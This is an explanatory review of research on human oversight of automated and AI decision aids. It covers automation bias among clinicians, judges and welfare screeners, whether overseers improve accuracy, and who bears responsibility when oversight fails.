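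The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the flight instruments. The students with the aid responded far less reliably when it failed, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka's NASA report *Automation* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, and concludes that having the aid caused people to miss events, since people without one missed fewer. The aid also modestly improved performance on all the events where it did not fail.

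*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a similar pattern in a simulation with 120 medical students. In simple cases, correct warnings reduced the number of prescribing errors the students missed by 38 per cent compared with no help. When the software was wrong, they missed 33 per cent more than with no help. They also accepted about two-thirds of its false warnings in simple cases and about half in complex ones, so a harder task did not make them follow the software more.

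People miss a machine's errors partly because their attention is divided. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to handling several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. But people can also look at evidence that contradicts the machine and explain it away, or look at it without taking it in.

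A guard who has stopped taking alerts seriously, as the guards in Melbourne may have, trusts the machine too little, which is the opposite problem. The same guard could still make errors of omission, for example by ignoring a suspicious bulge because the scanner didn't go off. False alarms can therefore lead people to disregard a machine's warnings but still assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning.

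### Checking an AI's medical advice

Experience only partly protects people against a machine's errors. In a 2023 experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to assess, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

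Language models can also cite sources that a doctor can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases. They then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Citations helped when the model was right, since physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they saw support for it and 34 per cent if they didn't.

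This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a physician already inclined to switch may have read the sources more generously. There were also few cases. Still, a relevant-looking citation seems to be a poor safeguard if it reassures physicians just as much when the answer is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports a much lower rate of automation bias. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first without AI advice and then with it. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above a threshold. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting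 estimates worse.

The 7 per cent figure counts all assessments, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated the same way, the rate of harmful reversals among Chanda and colleagues' physicians was only 3 per cent (23 of 736 decisions). Yet those physicians gave up 35 per cent of their correct answers when the model was wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can catch the machine's errors should look at the rate for cases where the machine was wrong, because the rate for all cases will be low whenever the machine is usually right.

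### Skills that people no longer use

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Operators therefore do the hardest work, including taking over when the machine fails, but no longer get the daily practice that would prepare them. A pilot who rarely flies by hand may have to do so for the first time in months when the autopilot can't cope with a storm.

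Bainbridge's paper was an argument about industrial plants, not an experiment, and direct evidence of lost skill is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured it in clinicians who had used AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced a program for detecting polyps. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

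That is a fall of about a fifth, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured. But they had no comparison group and did not assign patients at random, so some other change between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using a detection program. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

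| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the program. Once it was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from its initial level. The experienced doctors' results don't rule out a small loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

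The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. They used different measures. The Norwegian trial removed the program altogether, whereas the Polish centres used it routinely but still did some examinations without it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. For now, the evidence that AI causes doctors to lose skill is weaker than it would seem from the Polish figures alone. Neither study tested Bainbridge's hardest case, in which someone must take over suddenly after months without practice.

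### Training, explanations and deciding first

Training can reduce one kind of automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied people working alone and in two-person crews, and taught some of them about automation bias. The trained people followed fewer wrong recommendations (errors of commission) but missed just as many problems that the machine failed to flag (errors of omission). This makes sense, because a wrong recommendation can make a trained person suspicious, while a missing warning doesn't. Crews did no better than individuals, which is discouraging for rules that rely on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes.

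Letting people see the machine fail during training may be more effective. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites earlier experiments in which people who saw errors during training checked the system more when they later used it. An employer would have to collect or invent realistic errors, and people who see too many may start to reject good advice.

Explanations have not reliably helped people catch a machine's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation can help a person find a mistake if it includes something they can check, but it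 can also just make the advice more persuasive.

Having people decide before they see the advice makes them start from their own reading of the case, but it doesn't always stop them from giving up correct answers. Some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and some experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did so even though they had decided first. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tried AI as both a first and a second opinion, and doctors did better with either than with conventional resources, which also weakens the case for deciding first. Deciding first does leave a record of what the person thought, which a hospital needs in order to count the correct answers its doctors abandon. But people have to work through each case before getting any help, which takes up much of the time the machine might save. It wouldn't work at the stadium at all, because guards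 would have to search 80,000 people before looking at the scanner.

### Planted weapons and fresh guards

Airport X-ray machines in many countries occasionally insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the machine displays a message that it was a test. These tests are mainly meant to train screeners and monitor their performance, but they may also counter the prevalence effect by making targets seem more common.

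Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. People searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and one real search in ten contained a target. They found 74.4 per cent of the real targets when the researchers added planted ones, up from 68.7 per cent. False alarms stayed below 2 per cent. Feedback on the planted targets wasn't essential, though people who got it performed better overall. This feedback always concerned a target that was present, unlike feedback on ordinary searches.

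The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Detection of the letter that made up 80 per cent of the planted targets rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. An airport that planted only pistols might therefore do little to help its screeners find explosives. Planted cases also add considerable work. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, they added 50 searches to every 250.

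Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the projected images, but the performance data are secret, so outsiders can't judge the size of the gain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases were no more effective than double screening. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of searches with common targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and that these bursts also increased false alarms.

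The stadium could send in about 40 testers with dummy weapons. About 1 per cent of flagged visitors would then be carrying a real or dummy weapon, and each guard would meet about two of them a match. The testers would have to carry many kinds of weapon, and the club would need to make sure no guard treated a real gun as part of the exercise.

Good laboratory evidence supports rotation as a remedy for fading attention. Besides Mackworth's half-hour breaks, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such short interruptions take up about a tenth of the working time. Alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest would require twice as many people, unless the resting watchers could do other useful work. Information can also get lost whenever one watcher hands over to another. Rotation doesn't reduce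 the number of false alarms either, so a fresh guard still faces 1,100 flags for every real weapon.

The club could also change the scanner's settings. Suppose a less sensitive setting flags only three of the four weapons but cuts false alarms to 1 per cent. About one flag in 270 would then be real, and each guard would have 40 people to search instead of 200. If the guards found only 27 per cent of flagged weapons before, like the players in the game, they would now need to find more than 36 per cent to stop more weapons than before. The club would have to test the guards and the scanner together to learn whether they would.

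## Whether human oversight improves decisions

An overseer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also spoil results that were right, so a test of oversight has to count both. Suppose a program is right with probability *a*, and the person who reviews its outputs corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct outputs. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

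If a program is right 95 per cent of the time, it makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. An overseer who corrects 40 per cent of those errors but spoils 5 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs will remove 200 errors and introduce 475, so accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 92.25 per cent. An employer who counted only the corrections might conclude that the oversight was working.

With these figures, the overseer raises accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs. More generally, *c* divided by *w* must exceed *a* divided by (1 − *a*). For this program that is 19, so the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If the program were right only 80 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 4, and the same overseer would raise accuracy to 84 per cent. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio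 would have to exceed 99. So if a supplier improves the program, an overseer who used to raise accuracy can start to lower it, even while correcting and spoiling outputs at the same rates as before.

However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 20 of the program's 500 errors are grave, each doing a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, and the overseer's 200 corrections include 18 of those 20. If the overseer's own 475 mistakes are all ordinary, total harm falls by about 60 per cent, although the number of mistakes rises from 500 to 775. If 16 or more of the overseer's mistakes are grave, the benefit disappears. Most experiments on oversight measure accuracy, so they could miss either effect.

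### Policies that count on the overseer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the effective oversight that the policies assume. Second, an agency can therefore adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the overseer as the safeguard, while the problems with the algorithm remain. Even so, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

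An experiment in Switzerland supports both of Green's criticisms on a small scale. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as region and favourite subject, and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources made nearly identical predictions. Some participants had to submit the prediction unchanged, and others could adjust it. Those who could adjust it did so 63 per cent of the time, and their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the unchanged predictions.

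That loss is small. It is more worrying that people intervened less on the worst predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. They adjusted 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the others, and their adjustments to the worst predictions were also smaller.

But the participants had little chance of telling which predictions were bad. They knew only the nine facts that the model had used, and they received no feedback during the task. A teenager who did much better than the profile suggested would have looked the same to them as one who did as expected. The experiment is good evidence that people add little when they have no information of their own, but weaker evidence that an official who can phone the applicant would also add little.

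The study is also relevant to Green's second criticism. Participants preferred the model to the human adviser in 66 per cent of choices when they had to accept its predictions, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. Being able to adjust the predictions also made participants more confident in their answers, although the results were slightly worse.

Experiments on criminal risk scores are harder to interpret because whether the results look good depends on the comparison. In one by Green and Chen, described in the review *Man and machine* (2026), people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people without them but less accurately than the algorithm alone. This might satisfy a court that wants to help its judges, but it shouldn't satisfy one that wants them to catch the algorithm's errors.

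Wrong recommendations also affect people's judgment directly. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. They saw the system's assessment either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect assessments influenced their judgments, particularly when they saw the assessment first.

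People may also follow an algorithm selectively. In another experiment, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This is known as selective adherence, and it happened with both human and algorithmic advice.

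Selective adherence could hide bias in hiring. If a program underrates applicants from a minority, a recruiter who is prejudiced against that minority may accept those scores as plausible while questioning low scores for everyone else. The recruiter's overall correction rate, *c*, might look respectable even if it was close to zero for the minority applicants' scores, the errors that the employer most wanted to catch.

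### Judges who override a risk score

Unlike students predicting test scores, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial have plenty of experience and a lot at stake. They often override algorithms. In one study covered by *Man and machine*, judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, 70 per cent of the time.

Such overrides are hard to evaluate because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a hearing or committed another crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes and applied them to bail decisions in an American city. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better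 than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

According to *Man and machine*, the better judges seemed to pick more relevant signals from information the algorithm didn't use. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating conditions or who faced violent charges involving an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, and 10 per cent of them is about six people, so these differences only hint at how to pick good overseers.

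*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared a judge alone, a judge with a risk score and the score alone. The score did not make the judge's decisions to impose cash bail more accurate and, in contrast to the earlier study, letting the score decide would have made them worse. Both findings can be true because the studies covered different judges and algorithms. But a government can't assume that an algorithm is better than its judges just because an algorithm somewhere else was.

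Recommendations can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

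Judges responded to these recommendations unevenly. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. An even earlier analysis, also of Kentucky, attributed the widening partly to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more, and partly to judges overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. So even an unbiased score could have led to more unequal decisions, because judges decided when to use it.

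Public pressure does not seem to make judges noticeably better at using algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

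### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence that overseers can catch a machine's errors. Workers on the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the program predicted a high enough risk that a child would later be removed from home, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

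Some time later, the county discovered that the program had been miscalculating some of its inputs, for instance because certain database queries had wrongly returned zero. Most of the displayed scores were close to what they should have been, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 reports.

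The workers had not ignored the program. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices became more closely aligned with the risk scores. They didn't follow the scores blindly either:

- **Scores that were too low.** Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.
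- **False mandatory flags.** Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the program had marked by mistake.

The workers were clearly better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still investigated more than half of the families the program wrongly flagged, and outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern for scores that were too high. This may suit a child-protection agency, since missing a case can be the worse error, but unnecessary investigations are also hard on families.

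The "correct" score was also only a prediction, so a worker who departed from a wrong score was not necessarily right about the child. There is some evidence from later decisions that these departures were justified. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

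These workers may have done better than the students in Zurich because of several features of their job. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these features helped, but could not test the causes because they were studying past decisions. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they still had the correct information when the program's inputs were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. They also had the authority to disagree with it, though a supervisor sometimes had to approve.

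Judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, but most of those Angelova and colleagues studied did worse by using it. One difference may be that call workers and judges are correcting different kinds of error. A call worker who knows from the file that a family has been investigated four times has good reason to distrust a low score. A judge who overrides a sound risk score is trying to improve on a forecast of a stranger's behaviour, and people tend to forecast behaviour badly. If this is right, an overseer is more likely to succeed at checking the facts behind a prediction than at improving the prediction.

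### Fewer readings, more cancers found

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI procedure, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

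Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

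The radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. The last row of the table matters because cancers that appear between screenings tend to be more aggressive, and some are cancers that the screening missed. The fall from 93 such cancers to 82 could easily be due to chance. But Gommers and colleagues showed what they had set out to show, that the new procedure was not much worse on this measure.

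This is strong evidence for that way of working. The trial measured the effect of adding the program to radiologists' readings, and it showed that one reader could safely replace two for many of the scans. But no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added or whether they catch the program's errors.

The hospital also used the program to decide where a second radiologist would be most useful, rather than adding a doctor at the end of an automated process to approve its output. Cancers are more common among the high-risk mammograms, which may itself have made them easier for the radiologists to spot, since psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss rare targets. A hospital that kept its old procedure and asked a tired radiologist to confirm the program's assessments could not expect the same results.

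People and AI can also work together without either overseeing the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study that combined diagnoses from people and AI models, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people alone or AI alone because the two made different kinds of error, which tended to cancel out. Nobody in such a group has to judge when the AI is wrong, which the bail judges mostly failed to do. Written cases are more clear-cut than those of real patients, though, and a hospital would have to pay several doctors for each diagnosis.

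### Which tasks, and who is better at them

One could cite individual studies for or against almost any kind of oversight. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

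On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. If only accuracy mattered, an organisation would on average have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

The average hides large differences, and relative skill explains more of them than anything else Vaccaro and colleagues examined. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One set of experiments shows this neatly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

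| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the accuracy formula, the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. The people reading hotel reviews spoiled more answers than they corrected. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference has to come from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

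This complicates the case for human oversight of very capable systems. An organisation usually buys an AI system because it performs better than its staff, which is when the staff's corrections tend to do harm. AI has also improved enormously since the last of these experiments, so it now outperforms people at many more tasks. A bank whose employees improved on the decisions of its previous program can't assume they will do the same with a new one.

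The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Most legally required oversight is of the first kind, such as an official approving or rejecting a benefit claim.

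Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference, although many researchers had focused on them. Dividing the task in advance, so that the person and the AI each do the part they are better at, looks more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant.

These findings aren't enough to determine whether a particular job needs an overseer. The experiments varied widely, and the differences that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of the variation. Most measured average performance, so an overseer who made ordinary results slightly worse but prevented a rare disaster would count as a failure. The Allegheny call workers were useful partly because the program broke, and an experiment with a working program can't detect that benefit.

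### Evidence before use

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only if the public then approved this justification through a democratic review. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who at present usually have to show that an overseer is failing.

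Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. If the evidence is missing, the two proposals could have opposite effects. Green's would stop the agency from using the algorithm. Because Walter's condition applies to the overseer, a company might take it as permission to remove the person and keep the algorithm.

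An agency may struggle to produce realistic evidence before it uses a system. No ethics board would let researchers show deliberately wrong risk scores to people handling real reports of child abuse. Researchers could use invented calls, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers may behave differently when no child is in danger. The county learned how its staff dealt with wrong scores only because it was already using the program, and a strict version of Green's rule might have prevented that use.

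Despite that difficulty, an agency could start with a limited randomised trial. The mammography trial and the bail trial both tested new systems on real people with a great deal at stake. A limited trial would show whether decisions improve overall, but probably not how staff respond to a rare failure. For that, the agency would still need simulations and honest reporting when something goes wrong.

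The evidence can also go out of date. The Allegheny workers had learned to assess reports without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the program was introduced would be as good at noticing its errors. If they aren't, an agency could pass Green's test in its first year and have ineffective oversight ten years later with the same software, so the approval would need an expiry date.

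The baseline an agency must use also matters. Suppose officials are right 80 per cent of the time alone and 88 per cent with an algorithm, while the algorithm alone is right 92 per cent of the time. This is roughly the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found on average. If oversight must improve on the algorithm alone, the agency fails the test, and the public is left with unaided officials who are right 80 per cent of the time. Letting the agency compare the new arrangement with its current one would be more sensible, but it should then describe the algorithm as an aid to its officials rather than the officials as a safeguard against the algorithm.

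Democratic review might not reject ineffective oversight either. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment strongly favoured having a human monitor important algorithmic decisions, averaging 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), although the monitors there had made decisions worse. If the public shares this preference, it might approve oversight that is reassuring over oversight that works. The election study also gives little reason to think that public attention improves how officials use algorithms, though voting on a judge is very different from examining evidence about a system before anyone uses it.

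Several of the human roles that Crootof and colleagues list have little to do with accuracy. If an agency involves an official mainly to give people a hearing, Green's proposal can accommodate this by having the agency test whether the official does so. The agency should still measure how much the arrangement reduces accuracy, so that the public knows what it is giving up for the hearing.

Much of that measurement needs only good records. An agency that stores each recommendation, the official's decision and the outcome can estimate how many errors its officials correct and how many correct recommendations they wrongly override. Measurement is harder when a decision makes it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. Nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial, so an agency that counts only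 the outcomes it can see might badly misjudge its overseers.

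## Who is responsible when oversight fails

Some harmful decisions will get past an agency's overseers, however carefully it tests them. Sometimes nobody may deserve the blame for the harm, as writers on responsibility gaps fear. But people may also put too much blame on whoever worked most directly with the system.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which no one is responsible. The argument has four steps:

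1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if it does that, and the manufacturer if it does something else.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
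4. When such a machine causes harm, nobody had enough control over it, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this wait. The mistake isn't a defect either, since the elevator can't learn without trying things that turn out badly. Matthias thinks the responsibility gap will widen because society can't do without such machines.

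The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The manufacturer couldn't foresee this particular wait but could foresee that the elevator would sometimes strand people. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. A haulage company that skips brake checks can't predict which lorry will crash, but we still blame it when one does. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

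Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. They can't know which healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis, but they chose to make such mistakes more common. That may have been the right choice, but they can still be asked to justify it.

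### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, because "responsibility" has several meanings:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
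| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose contractor can't or won't disclose why its software failed |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If engineers work out months after a crash why the software failed, they can explain the failure to the victim's family, but that doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. These gaps can also arise without machine learning. Large organisations already cause harm through many small contributions, none of which seems to deserve much blame on its own. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and AI makes it worse by adding more contributors and more opacity.

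Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply to Matthias that people can be culpable for an earlier decision to use an unpredictable system. Their examples are a commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Both "could and should have known better". They were wrong to use a system they knew was unpredictable, so its unpredictability doesn't excuse them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about the culpability of developers, who have less power over such decisions.

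This reply works only if the earlier decision was wrong. Suppose a company tests its self-driving cars thoroughly and they cause a tenth as many deaths as human drivers would. One of them still kills a cyclist in a way nobody foresaw. The company knew its cars would kill some people, but it had a good reason to put them on the road, so there may be nobody to blame for this death.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller think such a gap is acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technologically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they worry that engineers would end up deciding what counts as feasible. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent.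 That is a good reason to let people other than engineers help set the safety standard, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame for every death. The cyclist's family could still be owed an explanation and compensation.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, whereas the crumple zone of a car protects the driver.

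One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off cooling water pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of that water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. A relief valve had also jammed open, and managers had earlier ignored filters that kept clogging and had workers cut corners when testing valves.

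Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the meltdown, but objects that focusing on the operators hid the people who had designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated it.

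Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common this kind of blame is. An experiment gives some evidence that ordinary people assign it readily.

### Robyn and the Robocar

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 250 people with driving licences, of whom the 238 who passed the attention checks were included in the analysis. Each person read one of five stories about Robyn, who is supervising a partially automated car. After a long period without trouble, the car meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

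In one version Robyn was paying full attention. In two others Robyn was briefly distracted by looking for a podcast or wondering what to have for dinner. In the last two Robyn was distracted for longer, by reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were, on scales from 0 to 100.

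Participants mostly blamed Robyn. They rated the manufacturer's blame about 56 points lower than Robyn's and the car's about 65 points lower. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to take over, but this hardly changed how much they blamed Robyn. Rating Robyn 50 points less able to take over reduced the blame by only an estimated 3.5 points, which could be chance. They blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for deliberately doing something else, and they didn't shift blame to the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to intervene.

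The paper's title is a little stronger than the experiment's findings. The stories participants read left out that the crash was unavoidable and that people are bad at supervising automation for long periods. It also seems fair to partly blame Robyn for choosing to read the news, much as we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink. The daydreaming stories are better evidence of unfair blame, since people don't usually decide to let their minds wander.

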